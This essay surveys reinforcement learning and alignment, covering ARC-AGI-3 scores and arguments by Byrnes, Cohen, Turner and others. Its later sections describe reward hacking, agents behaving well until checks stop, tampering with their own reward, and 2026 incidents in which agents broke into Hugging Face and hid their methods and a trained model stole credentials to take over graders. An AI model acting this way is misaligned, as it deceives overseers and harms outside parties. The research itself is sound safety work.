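The agents that learned without human data all practised in worlds that people had programmed. Other agents practised in simulators learned from video, but people had to supply the recordings. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that learned simulators will free RL from human data. Sutton and Javed's agents would avoid it by learning their models from their own experience, but they would have to collect that experience in the real world, in real time.

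### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 gives a more direct comparison, because the player has to learn each game by playing it. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose tests the AI researcher François Chollet devised, released it in March 2026. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of legal actions, with no rules and no stated goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

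score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

People solved every game without instructions. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%, so an agent that learns by making thousands of attempts will do badly even if it eventually wins.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading language model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give the later scores. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, while the other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves.

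| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | 0.37% | — |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | — |

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who completed it. The Decoder's report from March describes a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players, so "human level" depends somewhat on which players are used for comparison.

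Reinforcement learners have done much worse. In 2025 a team from Tufa Labs won a preview of the contest with Stochastic Goose, a small network that used RL to learn which actions changed the screen. It tried a great many actions, and the approach failed when the organisers began to score efficiency. The same team then switched to a language model. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the new entry led the competition at the end of June, and that the second and third entries also used language models. Tufa found that hand-made tools hindered the model, and credited the improvement mainly to better base models and the ability to read images. By December its score had reached 72.56%, and no pure reinforcement learner has a published score close to that.

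The language models succeed by doing several things that Sutton wants from an agent. Astra tries an action, sees what changes and writes down rules in its own shorthand. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through one maze, added the rules for fighting guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a fixed procedure. A language model writes the game's rules as a program, corrects the program whenever it makes a wrong prediction, and plans inside it. This system scored 99% on the public games, when the best model alone had reached about 13%.

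So an agent can learn an unfamiliar world by trial and error without a perfect simulator, a visible score or thousands of attempts. The agents that do this best were first trained on a great deal of human text, which probably taught them about things like mazes and guards. They also learned the games without any change to their weights.

There are reasons not to read too much into these scores. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This fits Ord's claim that RL teaches narrow skills. ARC-AGI-3's games themselves are predictable and have fixed goals, so they contain only some of the real world's difficulties.

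### A learning rule that nobody wrote

Pure RL might need fewer trials with a better rule for learning from them. People wrote the rules that AlphaZero and Dreamer use to update their networks. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues used a computer to find the rule instead.

They used two kinds of network. An agent's network plays a game, while a *meta-network* takes the agent's predictions and rewards as input and outputs how those predictions should change. This replaces the rule a person chose in the noughts-and-crosses example, which moved each position's value towards the value of the next one. The meta-network also determines how to change extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. Many agents learn in many games at once, and training adjusts the meta-network so that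 these agents earn more reward.

The rule discovered from 57 Atari games did better on those games than every rule designed by people, including MuZero's. It also worked on games not used to discover it, and beat the published results on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels. A second rule, discovered from 103 environments, did better still on several unfamiliar tests, so more varied experience produced a better general method of learning.

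This is a good answer to the complaint that RL depends on human designers, and it suits Silver's programme at Ineffable. It does less to overcome the obstacles outside games. Each new agent still started with no knowledge of its game, and the discovery took hundreds of millions of steps in each of many simulated worlds, all of which provided a score. A learned rule that let a robot master a new job in a hundred tries instead of a hundred thousand would matter a great deal, but Oh and colleagues tested theirs only in simulation.

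### What would decide it

ARC-AGI-3 could provide a fairer test than it has so far. A laboratory could train a successor to AdA in a huge variety of generated worlds, with no human recordings or text, and then give it the hidden games. If the agent learned them in about as many actions as a person, that would refute the claim that fast learning requires pretraining. If it still needed thousands of actions, however many worlds it had practised in, that would support Karpathy's view that an agent needs something like evolution first.

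Researchers could test trial and error outside games by training several agents in increasingly varied simulations, then having each one learn the same physical jobs, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen or running a chemistry experiment. They should count how many real attempts each agent needs. If the number keeps falling as the simulations become more varied, Ineffable's plan could work. If it levels off at tens of thousands, an agent will need either human knowledge or much better continual learning.

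The question is harder to answer for language models, because their biggest gains from reinforcement learning have come where a computer can check the answer. A developer could train one on work with slow and disputed results, such as running small businesses for a year, and compare it with an otherwise identical model that had only read about business. The comparison would need hundreds of businesses, because one success-or-failure result a year from each would not show much.

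## The argument that a pure reinforcement learner would be harder to align

If Ineffable Intelligence or Oak Lab builds an agent that learns most intellectual work from its own experience, its owners will still have to make it try to do what they want. Researchers call this problem *alignment*. Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on alignment for this kind of agent, thinks the problem is much harder than it is for a system that began by copying people.

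In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will have more in common with MuZero than with chatbots, and he isn't defending language models as a route to AGI. He disagrees with their view that they know, at least in outline, how to control such AI.

### Where skills and motives come from

Random outputs almost never produce competent behaviour, so an AI's skilful behaviour must have an explanation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that this explanation is different for pure reinforcement learners and large language models.

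A language model acts as it does mostly because a person would have done something similar in that situation. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next word in a training text is "sorry", the model becomes more likely to write "sorry" there. As it learns to write like people, it also acquires the habits and desires behind their writing. Most people who give friendly advice aren't plotting against the reader, so a model that has learned to write like them probably isn't either.

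A pure reinforcement learner takes an action because it is part of a plan, and the plan appeals to it because of rewards it has received. Such an agent can learn from watching people without adopting their goals. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who queue get some after a few minutes, but it has no reason to join the queue unless it already likes ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's feelings doesn't make the observer care about him either, just as hunters can work out what an animal wants without caring about it. AlphaZero does a simple version of this when its search works out the opponent's strongest replies, which it uses only to win.

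Most people do care about Ahmed a little. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, through which the brain's reward system makes kindness and fitting in feel good. On this account people are reinforcement learners too, so reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't have to produce a callous agent. But Byrnes argues that it will by default unless the reward makes the agent care about other people's welfare for its own sake, and nobody knows how to write that reward. If cooperation benefits the agent in 95% of situations, a callous agent will cooperate in all of them and look just like a kind one in those situations.

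Byrnes guesses the probability that a language model would correctly answer a difficult proof question at each stage of training, to show how much of its skill comes from copying. He calls the example somewhat made up. The last column converts his guesses into bits, counting one bit each time the probability doubles.

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | — |
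| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 95% of the bits, a little less than the 99% that Byrnes attributes to imitation elsewhere in the essay. This supports his claim about skill, but it doesn't show where the motives come from. Three bits are enough to pick one motive out of eight, so a small amount of RL could redirect a lot of copied skill towards a different goal. Byrnes partly agrees, and says that people should worry more about language models as developers use more RL. A reader commenting on his later essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objects that developers already use much more RL, and that these systems might still keep human-like goals because they started from imitation.

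A pure reinforcement learner has no such starting point. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the system Silver's company is building as having no pretraining or imitation, so Byrnes's argument fully applies to it. The argument applies less clearly to Oak Lab, since Javed doesn't object to pretraining. An Ineffable agent might still learn to copy people when copying earns reward. It could also learn that people hate being deceived, but that knowledge would be useful both to an agent that wants to be honest and to one that wants to avoid getting caught.

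### When the reward is wrong

Trying to avoid these problems by rewarding the right things can fail. The best-known example involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in 2016 to train an RL agent. Players are meant to finish the race quickly and ahead of other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for making progress. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

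The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles, timing its turns to hit them each time, while it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, yet its average score was about 20% higher than human players'. This is *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The learning algorithm worked correctly. Circling scored more points than racing, and the reward did not specify that the purpose was to race.

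AlphaZero could not have this problem with chess, because winning is both what the designers wanted and what they measured. Outside board games, the two usually differ. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applies eight simple sanity checks to published rewards for training self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly all of them, even though RL specialists wrote these rewards for a fairly well-defined job.

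Byrnes applies the same test to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose. If a fitness assistant earns reward for the steps its user takes, it could force the user to exercise all day. If the reward comes from a wearable tracker, the assistant could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An assistant whose reward depends on the user's Spanish exam result in five years could bribe the examiner. It could also start by acquiring as much money as possible, since money would help with almost any way of raising the mark.

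These examples sound silly because a person would know what the user meant. A capable enough agent would also know, but its reward comes from the tracker, and understanding the user's intention doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to follow it. Sceptics often reply that a chatbot asked to help make paperclips doesn't try to turn the world into a paperclip factory. Byrnes agrees, but thinks this is because the chatbot learned from people how to respond to requests. Its behaviour is therefore little evidence about an agent that never learned that way.

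Silver and Sutton value RL most for this same ability to find unexpected solutions, so they object to letting human raters limit it. A DeepMind team has worked on a method called MONA that deliberately imposes such a limit. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer judges it to be, so the agent gains nothing from a long plan that the overseer can't follow. A Go program trained this way might never learn to play Move 37, but it would also be less likely to learn to cheat without anyone noticing. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that AGI probably needs long-term goals, though he regards this as bad news.

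### When the goal is wrong

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this using CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level.

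The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which one its designers intended. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from ordinary incompetence because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

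Another of their experiments is closer to what worries alignment researchers. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking one up was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use. It had come to treat a means to its goal as a goal in itself. Money and computing power are useful for so many purposes that an agent trained in the real world might come to value them for their own sake too.

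When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent ignored it far less often. But they knew which two goals the agent might be confusing. The designers of an agent for the real world would have to think of all the goals that fit its training equally well, then train it in situations where those goals lead to different behavior.

Byrnes explains the failure in terms of the value function, which is the agent's learned estimate of future reward. When an agent considers a plan it has never tried, it relies on this estimate, which matches the real reward in familiar situations but can be badly wrong in new ones. People's learned values can also override the reward their brains would deliver. For example, a highly addictive drug would be very rewarding, but many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicts. Refusing is sensible from the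 person's point of view, but to a programmer who had chosen the reward, it would mean that the agent was pursuing something else.

Sutton and Javed's agents would have an advantage here because they keep learning after release. A CoinRun agent that was still learning would miss some coins, fail to earn reward, and correct its values. Byrnes therefore thinks goal misgeneralisation matters less for such agents than many language-model researchers assume. He makes exceptions for experiences the agent deliberately avoids, as with the drug, and for actions it can't undo. Correction would come too late if an agent had already copied itself to a computer its owners don't control or edited its own reward.

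Continual learning also makes earlier safety tests less informative. An agent that passed its tests in January might have new ideas, new options and different values by June. Byrnes adds that a supervisor can't easily spot-check its decisions. If the agent has spent six months planning a company, judging any one decision may require knowing much of what it learned in that time.

### Why correcting faults may stop working

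RL researchers routinely deal with these failures. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward or the training environment. For example, OpenAI could have given the CoastRunners boat points for passing markers along the course. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop, and expects it to keep working for a while. The boat could not interfere with this process because it had no information about its programmers.

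A more capable agent may be able to predict that people will correct it, and plan around the correction. Byrnes compares this to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. The agent only has to want something its owners don't want and realize that they will stop it if they find out. It doesn't need a special desire to survive or rebel.

A hypothetical fitness assistant can earn 6 points a day by coaching its user well, or 10 by shaking the tracker. The user checks its work for the first 50 of 100 days. If the user catches it cheating, it has to coach honestly from the next day on.

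Always coach honestly: 100 × 6 = 600 points

Cheat on the first day: 10 + 99 × 6 = 604 points

Cheat once the checks stop: 50 × 6 + 50 × 10 = 800 points

An agent that can work this out will behave perfectly for 50 days. The user can't predict from its record during that time what it will do next, because an honest assistant would have produced the same record.

The result depends on how much weight the agent gives to future points. If each day's points count for only 90% as much as the previous day's, cheating on the first day is worth about 64 points and waiting is worth about 60. This short-sighted agent cheats at once, so its owner can see the problem and fix it. The long-term agents that Silver and Sutton want have the most reason to wait.

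The calculation also assumes that the agent knows when the checks will stop and never makes a mistake. Real agents would probably start by hiding their faults clumsily, which would give people some warning. Byrnes doubts that this would help much, because developers would treat each clumsy attempt as another bug and adjust the training until the attempts disappeared. They might then have an agent that hid its faults better. This seems too pessimistic about developers who know about the danger, but a company with a product to release could realistically act this way.

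### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a more extreme conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world.

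The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which by putting paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1, it has learned that controlling the camera works better than improving the world.

It would then want to keep this arrangement safe from anyone who might remove the paper, including its designers. However secure the arrangement was, the agent could always use more energy to make it slightly more secure. People need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be catastrophic. They rely on six assumptions:

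1. The agent can come up with explanations of its surroundings at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and runs an experiment if the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended.
4. The experiment that separates the explanations is cheap.
5. With enough ways to act, the agent can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out.
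6. It will probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

The argument doesn't apply to every AI. An agent that can do very little may be unable to take over its reward, whatever its goal. An agent that maximises reward only over the next few minutes has little reason to secure it for centuries. A system that imitates people isn't choosing its actions to maximise reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss both short horizons and imitation as possible ways to avoid the danger.

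Alex Turner, who later worked at DeepMind, disputes that a trained agent will want reward. His 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" points out that a training algorithm uses reward to change an agent. A language model trained with GRPO, for example, doesn't need to know that the rewards exist.

Turner's argument can be applied to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts litter in a bin. Training strengthens whatever thoughts led the robot to pick up the litter, so it may come to care about litter and bins. It has never pressed the button itself, so training has never strengthened the thought of doing so. If it later becomes clever enough to realise that it could press the button, it will judge the idea by the values it already has. Pressing the button does nothing about litter, so the robot may refuse to do it, for the same reason that a person refuses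 heroin.

This is a good objection to the assumption that every reinforcement learner has reward as its goal. It especially undermines Cohen and colleagues' second assumption, because an agent whose goal concerns litter has no reason to test where its reward comes from. But it is weaker against the designs that Silver and Sutton favour. MuZero plans with a model that predicts reward, and so would an agent built to Sutton's OaK design. Such an agent could predict that covering the camera would bring high reward without having tried it. Whether it would make that prediction depends on how its model generalises, which is hard to know in advance.

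Turner's objection also does little to answer Byrnes, whose argument applies whether the agent wants reward itself or something that reward has taught it to want. A robot that loved tidying up could be just as indifferent to people as one that loved having its reward button pressed. The tidying robot would at least have no reason to seize the button, and its designers might be able to use rewards to teach it better values, though they would need to know which rewards produce which values.

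### Silver and Sutton's answer

Silver and Sutton don't propose to write one reward and leave the agent to maximise it forever. Their adjustable mixture of measurements is also meant to keep the agent's goals in line with its user's. They call this two-level (or bi-level) optimisation, because the agent maximises the mixture while the system adjusts the mixture to make the user more satisfied. A fitness assistant might begin with this reward:

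reward = 0.8 × steps + 0.2 × sleep

If the user walks so much that they become exhausted and complain, the system might give the two measurements equal weight, so that the agent gets more reward by letting the user rest. One complaint can change thousands of later decisions. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning in this way.

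Silver and Sutton expect the same process to catch more serious mistakes. An agent told to make paperclips would notice that people were becoming worried or distressed and change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

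The comparison with human goals is fair. A company that pays its sales staff by the number of calls they make will soon get many short, useless calls and change the bonus. Revising a goal after seeing what it produces is often more practical than trying to write a perfect one, and it is better than making an agent's reward permanent.

Byrnes replies that being able to choose between rewards doesn't help if all of them are dangerous. Any weight on steps gives the fitness assistant a reason to shake the tracker. Putting all the weight on sleep gives it a reason to drug the user. Adding the user's satisfaction gives it a reason to threaten or manipulate the user into pressing the right button. If the reward depends on signs of distress, the agent can suppress the signs. Byrnes likens the range of possible rewards to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions, and challenges Silver and Sutton to write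 down a reward so he can show how an agent would game it.

Byrnes identifies a real gap in the proposal, though he hasn't proved that every possible reward is dangerous and thinks a safe one probably exists. Two-level optimisation is a faster, automatic version of the debugging loop. It should work well while the agent can't control what the user sees, says or feels, but the proposal doesn't explain why it would keep working once the agent can.

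Silver and Sutton mention two other safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adjust to changes that would confuse a fixed system, such as a pandemic or a broken piece of equipment. This is useful, but an agent that can learn to work around broken hardware might also learn to work around an off switch. They also hope that because physical experiments are slow, they will limit how fast AI can improve itself.

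The brake would work best on an agent that had to learn everything in the real world, as Sutton and Javed intend. It would slow Ineffable's agents less, because they will learn in simulations that can run much faster than real time, though keeping an agent inside a simulation might help to contain it. Neither kind of agent would need many physical experiments to improve itself by writing better software. Slow results also delay correction. If an assistant's advice takes a year to damage someone's health, the user may not know to complain until the year is over.

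Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They note that agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to step in, and that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make the agents harder to interpret. These concessions are significant because a developer who has fewer chances to intervene needs to understand the agent better.

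The announcements of Ineffable's funding in April 2026 offered reassurance about safety but didn't describe a method for achieving it. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), by the investor Lightspeed, says that powerful systems belong with people who take them seriously, and that Silver has thought carefully about what it means to release them. That may be true, and Silver has publicly supported treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. But Lightspeed doesn't say how the company will choose its agents' rewards, or what it will do if an agent starts to hide its behaviour.

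Sutton is less worried. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether people were projecting their fears onto AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that Sutton is happy to predict what those AIs will be able to do, and could reason about their motives in the same way. Sutton also told Patel in 2025 that digital or digitally augmented minds would inevitably succeed today's humans. Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a global dictatorship. This leaves out first working out how to make superintelligence care about people.

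### Rewarding kindness, or not building an agent

Byrnes is less pessimistic than his description of callous agents might suggest. In *Foom & Doom 2* he points out that programmers will get to choose an agent's reward directly, which he expects to leave only one step of indirection between them and the agent's behaviour. He counts two between evolution and human behaviour, because evolution designed innate drives, which then shaped what people want. He also rejects the idea that a very intelligent agent must care only about outcomes. Someone can sincerely want to be a good friend, and use all their intelligence to be one, without treating friendship as a means to some future state of the world.

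Byrnes's main reason for hope is that kind people exist. In *Reward Function Design*, his guide for other researchers, he writes that human social instincts seem to prove that some rewards produce agents that aren't ruthless. He suspects that the relevant part of the brain's reward system is equivalent to between a few dozen and a few hundred lines of code. Nobody has worked out what those lines are, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he asks more researchers to try.

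Byrnes thinks the reward will have to depend on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does. A reward based only on observed behaviour can't distinguish an agent that avoids doing wrong from one that avoids getting caught. Including the agent's thoughts could in principle distinguish them, but the designers would need a reliable way to read those thoughts, and the agent might learn to think in ways that made those readings wrong.

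Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather not build such agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. People could use it to speed up research, or to check another AI's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm.

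A Scientist AI would have no reward to get by cheating and no reason to behave well only until people stopped checking it. But Silver and Sutton think an agent makes discoveries by acting, seeing what happens and choosing what to try next. A Scientist AI would have to rely on people or other machines to run the experiments it suggested. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer, so its owners would have to control how people used it.

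Bengio and colleagues don't consider language models a safe alternative either. People deceive one another and try to stay alive, and a system that learns to imitate them may learn to do both.

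## Are language models safer, and does reinforcement learning erode that?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini were more hopeful about language models than Bengio is. In their 2023 paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, they argue that agents built on language models are much easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL). They think anyone who is going to build AI agents should build them on language models.

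### The case for language agents

They use *language agent* to mean a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters each had a written life story. Every day, the program gave a language model each character's most important memories, and the model wrote a plan for that character, which it could revise as things happened. One character, Sam Moore, woke up wanting to run in a local election and spent the day persuading people to vote for him.

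The owner of such an agent can state a goal in words instead of turning it into a number. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an RL agent whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. With a language agent, they could have asked for the red brick to go on top of the blue one, because a language model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. A language agent told to win the CoastRunners race would also have no reason to circle in a lagoon.

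Stating the goal in words also helps with goal misgeneralisation. The agent in the chest experiment collected more keys than it could use, although it had earned reward only for opening chests. A language agent that knows what keys are for can work out that spare ones are useless. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it usually chose the gem. The colour and shape had always appeared together in training, but a designer can tell a language agent which one matters.

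People can also read a language agent's plans because they are stored as text, although the network inside the agent is as hard to interpret as any other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a weaker model could grade how dangerous each plan looks and stop the agent before it acts.

They put numbers on the argument, starting from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It multiplies the probabilities that safe AGI is much harder to build than dangerous AGI, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe:

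Carlsmith's estimate: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

With large reductions for language agents: 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05%

With smaller reductions: 0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 1.9%

The two revised figures differ by a factor of almost 40 because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried two interpretations of their phrase "very substantially". The numbers make the argument easier to follow but are not evidence for it.

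### Which premises still hold

The language agents of 2023 weren't very good. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) reports that AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two of the paper's examples, could usually write a sensible to-do list but lost track while working through it. Most people had given up on them by the end of the year. Reliable agents arrived in 2024, as developers shifted more of their effort from pretraining to RL.

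Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini warned that if language agents did badly at tasks that take practice, developers would have a reason to invest in RL. They suggested confining it to separate modules for narrow skills, but developers applied it to the language model itself.

| Premise in 2023 | Leading systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The owner states the goal in words | Still true |
| There is no reward function to game | False during training |
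| People can read the agent's plans | Mostly true, but less reliable |
| The model doesn't know that it is running an agent | False |
| The model's weights don't change while it works | Still true, with few exceptions |

The premise about reward was already doubtful in 2023. The program that ran the agent contained no reward, but the language model inside it had usually been trained with RLHF. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention elsewhere in the paper that RLHF can teach models to tell people what they want to hear.

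They used the last two premises to answer the objection that a more advanced model might develop its own goals and slip them into the agent's plans. They replied that the model wouldn't know its answers were driving an agent, so it would have no reason to mislead anyone. That reply no longer works, because developers now train models to act as agents. Models can also often tell when they are being tested. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes that model's awareness of evaluations as much higher than before.

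The fixed weights are still an advantage. A model that doesn't learn between tasks can carry out a long plan only by leaving itself notes, which people can read. Sutton and Javed's agents would keep what they learned in their weights, where nobody could easily find it.

### Why checkable tasks reward cheating

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks the answer and ignores how the model got it. Suppose a model works honestly on a programming task in 95% of its attempts and succeeds in a fifth of them. In the other 5% it tampers with the tests, which always works. Suppose also that each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it succeeds. Cheating succeeds five times as often as honest work, so the odds of cheating rise fivefold each round:

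| Round | Share of attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 97% |

Real training changes a model more gradually, but in the same direction. The pressure to cheat is strongest on tasks too hard for the model to do honestly. If a mistake in the tests makes a task impossible, RLVR can reward only cheating.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* reports that about 1,200 agents improvised a way to contact one another, although they had no tool for it. They worked out how the test generated its answer keys, then spent days trying to hide this in case a human scorer disqualified them. METR's investigation found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test scored them, rather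 than stealing the answers. This is more like the behavior of the CoastRunners boat than a rebellion, but agents that can break into another company's computers can do more harm than the boat could.

### How far the cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on badly made tests could change how a model behaves in general, which is more worrying than the cheating itself. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which models learned to reward hack in programming environments the company had used for real training. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, these models then misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work.

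Anthropic found that any of three measures helped: preventing the reward hacking, adding more varied safety training with human feedback, or using *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. Other research suggests why inoculation might work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful advice on other subjects, such as suggesting that a bored user try expired medicines. This wider change didn't occur when the user explained that the insecure code was for a cybersecurity class. A model that has permission to break a rule may learn less from doing so about what sort of character it is.

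Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. The models learned to reward hack reliably, but only some models and training runs showed the wider misbehaviour. Cheating can also become more serious without spreading to other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model on hacks that did little harm raised its rate of successful hacking on seriously harmful tasks from 28% to 78%. The model learned by imitating examples, and the tasks resembled one another, so the experiment is weak evidence about RL on real work.

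Anthropic ran a larger test in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used large-scale RL to train a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable. They think ordinary training could plausibly produce a similar model if Anthropic didn't work to prevent reward hacking.

The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, did much more than exploit bad tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it stole credentials, searched for the answer key and tried to take over the grader. In another simulation, it attacked an outside company's systems after describing them as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack, which makes reward hacking a plausible cause of the real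 incidents.

Without a clear grader, however, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, according to Astral Codex Ten, and refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it to go rogue. The researchers could reverse these refusals by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader clearly visible.

Qi and colleagues found no sign that Hacker-Opus was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond its current task. The fitness assistant in the previous section behaved honestly for 50 days because it was optimizing for points it could earn later. Hacker-Opus was not pursuing later reward, so it cheated where its developers could see it. Qi and colleagues still warn that ordinary behavioural tests would barely have distinguished it from a well-aligned model, because few of those tests include a grader.

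### Whether models want the reward

Hacker-Opus often wrote about wanting to satisfy the grader. Paul Christiano, whose research helped establish RLHF, argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that training produces models that want high scores. Turner's litter-collecting robot is a reason to doubt this, since training can reward an agent a million times without giving it an interest in reward.

It is hard to tell which view is right from a model's behavior, because a model that seeks a high score and one that tries to do what its developers intended act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy was trained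 on claims that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other on the reverse. They put these claims in training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt and treat it as a test.

Both copies then took the same test. To finish a programming task, the model had to use a restricted tool after promising a supervisor that it wouldn't. The researchers measured:

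grader gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty

A model that ignores graders would have a gap of about zero, or a negative one if it follows its developers. The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single RL run that included no safety training. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these results:

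| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it expected to earn reward. When it expected graders to value honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version, so a test under that condition would have made it look like the more honest model.

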